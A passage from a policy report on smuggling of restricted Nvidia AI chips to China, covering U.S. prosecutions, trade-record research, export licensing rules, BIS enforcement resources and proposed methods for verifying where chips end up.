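A basic know-your-customer check (an inquiry into who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods) would have raised doubts about Hao Global. Hsu founded the company in 2014 and left it dormant for ten years before it began ordering some of the most powerful chips on the market. It operated from a vacant office suite, and its money came from companies abroad, including some in Thailand, Singapore and Malaysia. Hsu's supplier, in North Carolina, could have looked into the company's history and premises,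 and the bank could see where the money came from. Neither necessarily had all of this information. The supplier also didn't need an export licence to sell chips to a company in Texas.

In a second part of the investigation, agents followed chips through warehouses in New York, New Jersey and Virginia. Tyler Fox, a BIS special agent, described this part in *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a sworn statement against Benlin Yuan, who ran a Virginia IT company with a parent company in Beijing. The statement only had to show probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial. Fox alleges that a Hong Kong logistics company and its partners obtained Nvidia chips through straw buyers, who bought in their own names for somebody else. They allegedly told sellers that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries such as Taiwan and Thailand.

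In May 2025 agents received information about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent went there on 12 May and watched two workers cover Nvidia's labels with those of "Sandkyan", apparently an invented brand. One worker told the agent this was for "export purposes". By the next day, new labels on the boxes described the contents as an "Adapter Group". The agents seized the goods, which were worth about $30.3 million and included 91 boards with eight H200s each.

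The intended recipients thought the undercover agent had stolen the chips and offered him $1 million to return them. Yuan allegedly arranged for six people to inspect the goods before the payment. On 28 May, the day after the inspection, three lorries arrived to collect the chips, but BIS agents stopped them.

Fox's statement also explains how earlier shipments may have passed through customs. Exporters must file an electronic declaration for any shipment worth $2,500 or more, with a description and a destination. From March to May 2025, a New York shipping company declared a series of exports as adapters that needed no licence, and left the field for the control list entry blank. The declarations gave the final destination as an air freight facility near Toronto airport. But a transport document for three pallets of "adapter groups" in March named the Hong Kong logistics company as the final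 recipient.

Customs officers could have found the discrepancy by comparing the two documents. They could also have looked up the declared exporter, a Colorado company whose address was a shared office where nobody had heard of it. Fox says that smugglers often leave the control list field blank to conceal what they are shipping, so BIS could search the declarations for blank fields. The few suspicious declarations are hard to find among the many ordinary ones. The agents queried the New York company's filings in May, the month they learned of the warehouse.

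After the seizure, members of the network allegedly discussed a cover story that Yuan's company had bought the chips for use in the United States. One document they exchanged described another Colorado company as a shell that "cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny by BIS", and suggested building it a simple website. Yuan said in a voice message that the dates did not fit and BIS would have doubts. They seem to have worried more about someone checking the documents against the facts than about having to produce them.

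A smaller shipment shows how quickly the paperwork could change. In June 2025 agents found 85 older A100 chips, worth about $663,000, at a New Jersey warehouse whose staff said they handled only imports. The packing slip listed a German company as the destination. After the agents' visit, new documents appeared for a flight to Taiwan, with end-user certificates signed by a Singaporean company. BIS, which had tracked the chips from Yuan's office with help from one of his employees, detained the shipment before it could leave.

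According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), Yuan is charged with conspiring to violate the export rules, and Fanyue "Tom" Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, is charged with conspiring to smuggle goods. Hsu and Hao Global, by contrast, have admitted their crimes. Dallas Express, a Texas news outlet, reports that the authorities seized over $50 million of Nvidia hardware and cash, and that the court scheduled Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026.

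### The $170 million order

Less than two weeks after the first Super Micro indictment, prosecutors announced another case, over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English sought restricted chips from a Californian hardware company to ship them illegally to China through Thailand. The charge is conspiracy, which prosecutors can prove without showing that any chips reached China.

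CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* identifies Super Micro as a likely match for the unnamed supplier, because a purchase order in the indictment, dated 29 December 2023, lists a server model that Super Micro sells. Prosecutors have not accused Super Micro of wrongdoing in this case either.

The $170 million order averaged about $227,000 per server. If each server drew about 10 kilowatts, the full order would have needed about 7.5 megawatts. A buyer in Thailand with a real project that size should be able to name the data centre and put the seller in touch with its operator. As in the Super Micro case, the seller could have asked for this information before shipping anything.

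The table gives the latest reported step for each defendant in the three cases.

| Case | Defendant | Latest reported step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Sun | Guilty plea, October 2026 | The Straits Times |
| Super Micro | Liaw | Not guilty plea; awaiting trial | The Straits Times |
| Super Micro | Chang and Shao | Charges; both fugitives | The Straits Times |
| Gatekeeper | Hsu and Hao Global | Guilty pleas, October 2025 | U.S. Department of Justice |
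| Gatekeeper | Yuan and Gong | Arrests and charges, announced December 2025 | Arnold & Porter |
| $170 million order | Zheng, Kelly and English | Charges, March 2026 | U.S. Department of Justice |

Prosecutors continue to bring such cases. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a California technology company owner over more than $300 million worth of servers containing restricted Nvidia components.

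### Routes in trade and university records

Prosecutors start with suspects, but researchers can also look for the chips in public records. In September 2026, C4ADS searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records. Besides the university purchases, it identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total and averaged $268,000 each, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. These look like small deals, unlike the mass shipments that prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case.

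A shipment declared as adapters, like those in Gatekeeper, would not appear in such a search. This helps explain why the goods found in three years of trade data were worth less than half as much as those BIS found in one New Jersey warehouse. C4ADS considers its own figures almost certainly too low.

Even so, the 50 shipments are troubling because the exporters seem to have made little effort to hide what they were sending. An official with the same data could have found them by searching shipments to Hong Kong or mainland China for the names of restricted chips. The goods would usually have left by then, but the search would identify exporters whose next shipments deserve an inspection. Stopping those shipments would take help from governments along the route, since American officers cannot seize goods in a Malaysian port on their own authority.

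The universities are at the other end of the chain. They bought the chips, which cost about $30,000 each on average, as part of much larger contracts worth millions of dollars, through companies that C4ADS describes as "uncredentialed". Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. By this stage the chips are largely beyond the reach of American inspectors, but a serial number from one would still let Nvidia or the server builder look up the first buyer, and investigators could work forward from there.

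C4ADS also found that Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, has a complex network of owners who may have ties to China. If a company that large can leave its ownership unclear, the parent-company test in the chip rules is hard to apply to the small resellers that handle much of the trade.

### Which checks would have caught them?

In all three prosecutions, the first sale could pass as lawful, with a buyer in Texas, Thailand or elsewhere in Southeast Asia. The sellers relied mainly on information from the buyer, who had strong reason to lie. The alleged smugglers were willing to invent end users, leases and brands, so better forms would not have solved the problem. Evidence from sources outside the deal, such as a landlord, an electricity company, a bank or a company register, would have been more useful.

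Each case called for this evidence at a different point. The supplier could have checked Hao Global before its first order at almost no cost, and Hao Global should have failed that check. The sellers of the 750 servers and of the Super Micro machines needed to confirm that a data centre was ready for the machines. For goods already in a warehouse, the useful test is to open the boxes and switch on some of the machines. This takes more time and skilled staff, but it costs little compared with the servers.

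The checks at Super Micro also needed a compliance team that executives could not overrule. The team suspected Company-1 and stopped shipments, but if prosecutors are right, executives who gained from the sales were able to restart them. A rule that only the compliance team can lift a hold, and that it chooses the auditor, would have made this harder, unless the conspirators included someone on the team.

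In Gatekeeper, a warehouse operator described the pallets to investigators, and an employee passed on photographs and messages. In the Super Micro case, investigators had camera footage of the replicas. Smugglers who leave no such evidence may use methods that these checks would miss.

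## Could every shipment need a licence, whatever its destination?

The Super Micro case and the $170 million order both allegedly involved routes through Southeast Asia, where many buyers did not need a licence at the time. A worldwide licence requirement would in theory close such routes, because sellers would have to apply to BIS before shipping restricted chips to anyone abroad. BIS could then ask about the buyer while the seller still had the chips. The US government drafted such a requirement in January 2025 and again in early 2026, but has never enforced one.

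### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule (formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*) on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule extended the licence requirement for 3A090.a chips, and for computers containing them, to every country. How a sale was treated then depended mainly on which of three groups the destination was in.

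| Group | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies and partners | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | Companies headquartered in this group or the United States could receive chips there under a licence exception, with no quota |
| Most other countries | Including India, Israel, Malaysia, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | Licences available up to a national quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 |
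| Embargoed countries | Country Group D:5 and Macau | BIS would normally refuse a licence |

The quota of 790 million applied to the combined TPP of all the chips shipped to a country. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the quota allowed about 50,000 of them. The newer B200 has 2.5 times the TPP of an H100, so the quota would have allowed only about 20,000.

The quota had several exceptions. A buyer outside the embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without counting against its country's quota. A government could double its country's quota by signing a security agreement with Washington. Companies that met strict security standards could apply for approved status, which allowed a company headquartered in the middle group to buy the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s per country by the end of 2027.

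Large cloud companies from the United States and allied countries could, with approved status, build data centres in the middle group without a licence for each shipment. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country in the middle group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

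The quota would have seriously hindered the alleged Super Micro scheme. Epoch AI estimates that Company-1 bought about 80,000 chips in two years, more than the basic three-year quota for its whole country. To buy that many, it would have needed approved status, and to get that status it would have had to show BIS its security arrangements.

The exception for small buyers was easier to abuse. It let each company buy up to 1,700 chips a year without a licence, which would cost about $53 million at the price per chip that Epoch AI's Super Micro estimate implies. Ten front companies could have bought over half a billion dollars' worth a year this way. Anthropic, which supported the rule, asked the government in April 2025 to lower the limit because of the risk of smuggling.

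On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. BIS promised a formal repeal and a replacement, but it did not rescind most of the rule until November 2026, so for eighteen months exporters had to rely on an announcement that contradicted the regulations.

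### The draft of March 2026

The Trump administration then considered a worldwide requirement of its own. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported in early March that Commerce Department officials had drafted rules requiring companies to get permission for virtually all AI chip exports. The draft would have given Washington broad control over whether other countries could build AI data centres, and on what terms.

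The draft set tiers by the size of the order. This can focus officials' time on the largest data centres, where a single mistake could involve tens of thousands of chips. But a smuggler can split a large order into small ones. The shipments C4ADS found in trade records were already small, averaging about one server each.

On Friday 13 March, the website of the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews draft regulations for the White House, listed the draft as withdrawn and gave no reason. An administration official called any discussions of the proposal preliminary, according to Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

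### The case for licensing every export

BIS justified the 2025 rule partly by citing the danger that chips sold to other countries would end up in China. When only some destinations need a licence, a smuggler can register the next front company in a country that doesn't. BIS added five countries to the list in November 2026, after years of reports about diversion through Southeast Asia. With a worldwide requirement, BIS would not have to guess which country smugglers will use next.

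Universal licensing would also create a single record of authorised sales. A server sent directly from Taiwan to a customer in an unlisted country may never appear in American customs data. If every sale needed an application, BIS could see when several buyers gave the same address, or when the chips approved for a country needed more electricity than its data centres had. Grunewald found such a mismatch in Bangkok using press reports, but BIS could use the applications to look for one before the chips left.

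Requiring a licence application would also move the decision from the seller to BIS, which earns nothing from a sale and, unlike a private company, can consult intelligence agencies. Super Micro's compliance team allegedly had to argue with a founder who wanted the sale to go through.

But a licence requirement only stops people who apply for a licence or whose goods somebody checks. Neither plan would have covered Hao Global's purchases in the Operation Gatekeeper case, because they took place inside the United States. Nor would either plan have made it harder to declare chips as adapters.

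### The case against

The objections came from companies, foreign governments and eventually BIS itself. Nvidia opposed the AI Diffusion Rule from the start. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that Jensen Huang favours "extremely selective" controls. Huang argues that broad controls push other countries to develop their own technology and deprive American companies of the revenue that funds their research.

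Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, made a similar argument in February 2025. He warned that customers in countries such as Poland, India and Switzerland would doubt that they could rely on American suppliers, and that some would turn to Chinese ones. Microsoft and Nvidia both had a commercial interest in fewer restrictions, but their concern about reliability was reasonable. A data centre takes years to plan, and a buyer who can't be sure of getting chips in the third year may not start the project.

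But few buyers could have switched quickly, because Nvidia's main rival, AMD, is also American, and Huawei makes too few chips to fill the gap. A long-run shift away from American chips is more plausible. Chinese chipmakers held 41 percent of China's market for AI servers in 2025, according to Mills, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55 percent from about 95 percent in 2022. But China's government has also promoted local chips, so the American rules don't explain all of that change.

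Allies objected to their treatment. The rule put 10 members of the European Union in the allied group and the other 17 in the middle one, although goods move freely between them. On 13 January 2025, when the White House announced the rule, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The rule would also have strained the cooperation that American officials need to inspect warehouses abroad.

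Delay is harder to measure because neither plan took effect. Most chip exports are lawful, so honest buyers would do most of the waiting. The wait would depend on how many staff BIS had and how many orders qualified for an exception. The AI Diffusion Rule would have reduced the number of applications by exempting small orders and trusted companies, but the small-order exemption would also have been the easiest route for smugglers.

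### The H200 rule as a test

Since January 2026, BIS has licensed some chips for China under detailed conditions, which gives some idea of how well licensing works in practice. President Trump had decided in December 2025 to allow the sale of Nvidia's H200. The H200 has the same processor speed as the H100 but more memory, and is more than six times as powerful as the H20 that Nvidia sold in China earlier, according to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*.

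The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the conditions in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Before then, BIS presumed it would refuse such applications. It now reviews them case by case when the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits, but the B200 does not.

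To qualify for the easier review, an applicant must give BIS the following:

- the number of units already shipped to commercial customers in the United States, the chip's specifications, and an explanation of any changes to them
- evidence that the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users
- evidence that the total computing power of that model sent to China and Macau will be no more than half of what American customers have received
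- confirmation that the chips are not for military, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use, and that no prohibited party will receive them or use them remotely
- the final recipient's know-your-customer procedures
- a list of intended cloud customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran
- confirmation that any cloud provider using the chips will follow limits on who receives AI models trained on them
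- a description of the physical security at the recipient's site
- confirmation that an independent laboratory will test every shipment in the United States before export

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. It can test a sample from each batch but must choose the sample itself, a safeguard that would also have helped Super Micro's auditors. It checks that the chips are no more powerful than the application states, but not where they will go afterwards. The rule doesn't require the laboratory to record serial numbers, which could help investigators trace a chip that later turned up in the wrong place.

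Testing in the United States also means a detour, since TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. The United States collects a 25 percent tariff on H200s that pass through it on the way to China, according to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026). Chips sent to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial, as do chips for a Chinese company's data centre outside China. A company in Beijing can therefore find it easier to get a licence for an H200 at home than for its subsidiary in Singapore.

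The limit of half the American volume could restrict large orders, because Nvidia would need to have supplied at least two H200s to American customers for each one it sent to China. BIS relies on the company's own figures for this, although the rule says BIS will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications.

BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total. That is about 17 minutes per application, which seems far too little time to collect all this evidence from a customer in China.

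### What BIS approved and what arrived

Export licence applications are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish records of applications for China. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips and BIS had approved more than 879,000.

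The exact number was 879,868 chips across 21 approved applications, according to a BIS summary dated 11 May 2026 and reported in J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). That is about a quarter of the chips requested, and an average of almost 42,000 per approval. Some of the remaining requests may still have been under review rather than refused.

If all 3.4 million chips requested had been H200s, American customers would have had to receive 6.8 million for the requests to stay within the limit of half the American volume. That many H200s would equal almost a third of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. The requests included AMD chips, which have their own limit, but the calculation suggests that BIS could not have approved every request even if it had wanted to.

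The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. The applicant has to confirm that no military end user will get the chips, but the export rules define "military end user" separately from the Pentagon's list, so a listed company can still receive a licence. Approving these sales may be lawful, but it fits poorly with the military reasons BIS gives for the controls.

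Far fewer chips reached China than BIS approved. In February David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told the same committee that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The published records mark the approved chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

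Beijing was the main obstacle by then. It let a few important AI developers buy H200s but limited imports because it wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company had to keep most of its US-approved allowance outside the mainland. Grunewald's estimate of 40,000 H200s in mainland China by November is less than 5 percent of the number of chips BIS had approved by May.

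Many more H200s may be in Hong Kong, where about 600,000 were in storage in November, according to Mills, who cites the New York Times. Storing them there would meet both governments' conditions, since Hong Kong counts as China under the American rules but is outside the mainland. The figure is uncertain, though, because AiSeek reports that H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in July. Together with Kessler's testimony, this implies that most of the 600,000 would have had to arrive within about four months.

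### The empty office in Beijing

In November 2026 several news sites reported that BIS had approved a Chinese company whose office appeared to be vacant. These reports are all based on one New York Times investigation, so they do not independently confirm each other. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026) is a Turkish translation of that investigation.

The company, New Matrix, was 17 months old and had permission to build H200s into servers. Its registered address was in a new industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing, where the reporters found an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory didn't list New Matrix.

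The newspaper also used Chinese company records to connect New Matrix's owners to a private equity fund that the United States had put on a trade blacklist in 2024. Mills names the fund as Wise Road Capital. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies connected to the fund, but 彭 (2026), in *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*, points out that this is not an official finding. 彭 adds that the New York Times had described a similar case in September, involving Maginfra, another approved company.

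None of this proves that anyone diverted a chip. A company can register one address and work at another, and AiSeek notes that the reporting gives no number of chips for New Matrix. But the warning signs resemble those at Hao Global, and a visit or a call to the property manager would have revealed them. BIS should have resolved them before approving the company. The House committee goes further and says Nvidia's applications relied on "possible chip-smuggling fronts", although its chairman sponsored a bill to limit BIS's power over these licences.

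Pressure to approve sales may have weakened the review. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said Kessler had pushed staff to speed up the H200 approvals. If so, the time officials had to check the written conditions mattered more than the conditions themselves.

The test was also easy in some respects, because the 21 approved applications covered large sales to a country that BIS already regards as high-risk. Under a worldwide requirement, BIS would also receive applications from small resellers in countries it knows less well. Unless it had many more staff or exempted most orders, it would probably miss more companies like New Matrix.

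### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress has responded by trying to limit what BIS can approve. The AI Overwatch Act, championed by Senator Jim Banks, would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell chips, including the B200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026 would also require the administration to notify Congress before licensing advanced chips for China, and lawmakers would have 30 days to block the sale. Congress already reviews large arms sales in a similar way. The committees could examine each licence at the rate of 21 approvals in about six months, but they could not do so if every shipment worldwide needed one.

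According to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026), lawmakers put the act into the annual defence bill in July 2026, and Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften it. Faisal reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it.

The newest official text is the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December 2026. Its chip measures include the AI Overwatch Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The text was still a bill on that date, and Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reported that the House could vote on it within days. The article cites Chris McGuire,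 who says the bill would ban Blackwell exports to China for the next 18 months.

In the short run the ban would change little, because BIS already starts from a presumption of denial for chips as powerful as the B200. But BIS can reverse that policy quickly. It introduced the H200 rule without asking for public comment, and the rule took effect the day it was published. The act would prevent a similar change for Blackwell chips while the ban lasted. A front company that ordered B200s for a country outside the licensing list could still buy them without applying to BIS.

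## Can the US government check where chips end up?

BIS finds out where exported goods have gone mainly by sending someone to look. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*. These covered everything BIS controls, including aircraft parts and laboratory equipment as well as chips. Only 54 took place before the goods left. Officers posted at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent of the checks.

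### Budget and staff

Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal year 2026 (Torres, 2026). That was $44 million more than the year before, but well short of the Trump administration's request of $303 million, reported in Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). President Trump did not sign the funding law until 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026).

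The administration asked for $450 million for fiscal year 2027. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). Most of the new money would go to the enforcement unit.

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million | Torres |
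| Enforcement unit's budget | $122 million | $301 million | Kessler |
| Positions in the enforcement unit | 299 | 669 | Kessler |
| Enforcement officials posted abroad | 25 | 65 | Kessler |

Torres puts the enforcement share of the request at about $255 million, so the two sources may count shared costs differently. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* reports that the new positions would include 290 agents and another 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases.

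On 12 November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill, which would give BIS $414.2 million, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. This is 8 percent less than the administration wanted but 76 percent more than BIS received for 2026. The bill was still a committee draft six weeks into the fiscal year.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told House appropriators that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). In fiscal year 2025, the enforcement unit had a budget of $87 million and generated $192 million in penalties, according to the figures in Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. But fines are a poor measure of end-use checks, because a visit that discourages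 a buyer from reselling its chips brings in no money.

BIS has had few staff abroad for years. It had 11 export control officers overseas in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, when it ran about 1,500 checks a year. One officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, even though the largest alleged smuggling scheme went through that region.

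BIS also plans its staffing only a year at a time. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that the bureau had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024 but no long-term workforce plan.

### Records and data systems

More officers would help less if BIS kept poor track of their work. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined all 642 post-shipment checks that BIS opened on exports to China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. Staff had left 99 open for months or years, and 23 of those visits had never taken place. After 13 checks went badly, staff did not put the Chinese buyer on the watch list that triggers closer scrutiny of later licence applications. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the audit, because the case system could not alert them to overdue checks.

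The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), published a month earlier, covered Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. It found that BIS chose what to check by having eight specialists search millions of shipping records with manual queries and spreadsheets, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". One specialist looked at shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. None of them did a risk assessment, and most did not know or use the bureau's own targeting guide.

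The software could not combine data from different sources or flag suspicious shipments. A computer could easily find some of the warning signs in chip shipments, such as the blank control list fields in Operation Gatekeeper. BIS agreed to add automatic warnings to its targeting and said it was working on better tools, though this depended on funding.

The inspector general also asked BIS to estimate how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. BIS refused, arguing that staff would rush their visits to meet an arbitrary number. That risk is real, but the inspector general replied that BIS already sets yearly targets for checks. Without that estimate, Congress can't tell whether 65 officials abroad would be enough.

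### How far would BIS's checks go?

In fiscal year 2024 BIS selected 174 of about 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a post-shipment check, or one in 10,000. This ratio makes the coverage look worse than it is. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit because most American exports are harmless or outside its jurisdiction. A fairer test would compare the checks with the number of places that receive AI chips. The following example uses round numbers:

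- Exporters send one million controlled chips abroad in a year, in 125,000 servers with eight chips each.
- The servers go to 1,000 sites of equal size.
- BIS devotes a tenth of its 1,840 yearly checks to these sites, which allows 184 visits, and visits no site twice.
- The buyers at 20 of the sites have diverted their chips.
- A visit to one of those 20 sites always reveals the diversion.

If BIS chose sites at random, it would visit 18 percent of them and could expect to find 3.7 of the 20 diverting buyers. Even if the officers examined 20 servers on each visit, they would see only 3 percent of the servers.

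Now suppose BIS has a list of 100 suspicious sites. It visits all of them and spreads the other 84 visits at random over the remaining 900 sites. If *k* of the diverting buyers are on the list, the expected number that BIS finds is:

buyers found = *k* + (20 − *k*) × 84 ÷ 900

A useless list would contain two of the 20 by chance, and the result would again be 3.7. The table shows the results for better lists. Its last column assumes that the number of officials abroad rises from 25 to 65 and that visits rise in proportion, to 478.

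| How BIS chooses sites | Found with 184 visits | Found with 478 visits |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| From a list with 6 of the 20 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| From a list with 16 of the 20 | 16.4 | 17.7 |

With a very good list of sites to check, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would find more buyers who divert chips than a much larger staff visiting sites at random, though a mediocre list would do worse than the larger staff. BIS has some evidence that it can choose well, since nearly 20 percent of its checks related to Russia and Belarus ended with a violation or an unverified buyer. But it should keep some visits random, because smugglers may learn what gets a site onto the list.

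The example assumes that officers catch every diversion they could have seen on a visit. If they miss half, every number in the table falls by half. The replica servers in the Super Micro case suggest that missed diversions are a serious risk.

### Ways to inspect

Avellar and Grunewald compare several methods of checking where chips end up that could be in use within about a year. They rate each method by how hard it would be for state-backed buyers, companies hiding behind shell firms, and professional smugglers to evade. They based the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests. Private auditors accredited by BIS could carry out any of these methods, although no accreditation system exists yet.

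| Method | What it can show | Who would do it | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | Whether the papers for a shipment agree | BIS, an auditor or the exporter | Low |
| Site visit | Which chips are in the building that day | BIS or an auditor | High |
| Video from fixed cameras | Which chips are in view of the cameras | BIS or an auditor | Medium |
| Video tour directed by an inspector | Which chips the staff can show on request | BIS or an auditor | Medium |
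| Random return requests | Whether the owner still has a particular chip | BIS or an auditor picks the chip, and the owner ships it | High |

A reviewer can trace documents by taking a random sample of chips and comparing each licence with the invoice, purchase order and export declaration, then checking for the same goods in the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving records. This is cheap because nobody has to travel, and language models could do much of the reading. It can show that an American company is not selling directly to a prohibited customer. But smugglers can forge documents, and the reviewer loses track of chips that are resold abroad.

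Site visits give stronger evidence but cost more in travel and labour, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports. Before the visit, the company sends its floor plan, its inventory with serial numbers, and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The names matter because, according to prosecutors, one of the Super Micro defendants posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. On site, the inspectors compare a random sample of serial numbers with the records, look for tampered labels and test whether the machines work.

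An inspector also needs to know how many chips a site should have. BIS can use licence applications and export filings to see how many chips a company has received, but not how many it still holds. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. BIS already requires these logs, and reports twice a year, from data centres in one of its approval programmes, and it could extend that requirement to other buyers.

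Inspecting by video avoids travel but is easier to fake than an in-person visit, because AI can now generate convincing live video. For fixed cameras, Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each one in view of another and using cameras with a digital certificate that proves which device sent the footage. On a video tour, a staff member carries the camera while the inspector gives unpredictable instructions, such as opening a certain rack or holding up a code.

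Nuclear inspectors already use fixed cameras, but inspections can miss sites that governments don't declare. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared facilities and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. A camera in a data centre has the same weakness, because it can confirm that 500 servers are in the room but can't show whether the owner bought more.

BIS could check on individual chips through random return requests. It would choose a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to an American embassy, consulate or commercial office. An owner who had sold the chip to someone in China would have to find it in another company's data centre and fly it out in time. Returning a chip doesn't prove where it was being used, so Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use a large courier such as FedEx, which makes it harder to send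 the chip from the wrong country.

A few requests could reveal a large diversion. If a company has sold 5 percent of its chips, 50 random requests have a 92 percent chance of including at least one sold chip (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The burden on an honest owner would be modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips each year because of faults. At that rate, a company with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, so 50 returns would roughly double the number removed.

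The US government would bear more of the cost. It would need a register of every chip and its owner, secure storage at its embassies, and staff who could recognise a replica or a swapped serial number. Foreign resellers would also have to report each sale to the register, and BIS would struggle to enforce this without help from the resellers' governments. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

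### Should private auditors do the work?

Under Grunewald's proposal, private auditors would take over most site visits from BIS. Importers of certain goods would have to hire an accredited audit firm, which would inspect their sites and report suspected diversion to BIS. Accounting firms and testing companies such as SGS could compete for the work. BIS could make audits a condition of a licence, or let exporters skip the licence if the buyer accepts an auditor. Since November 2026, chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand have often needed a licence, so BIS could use either approach there.

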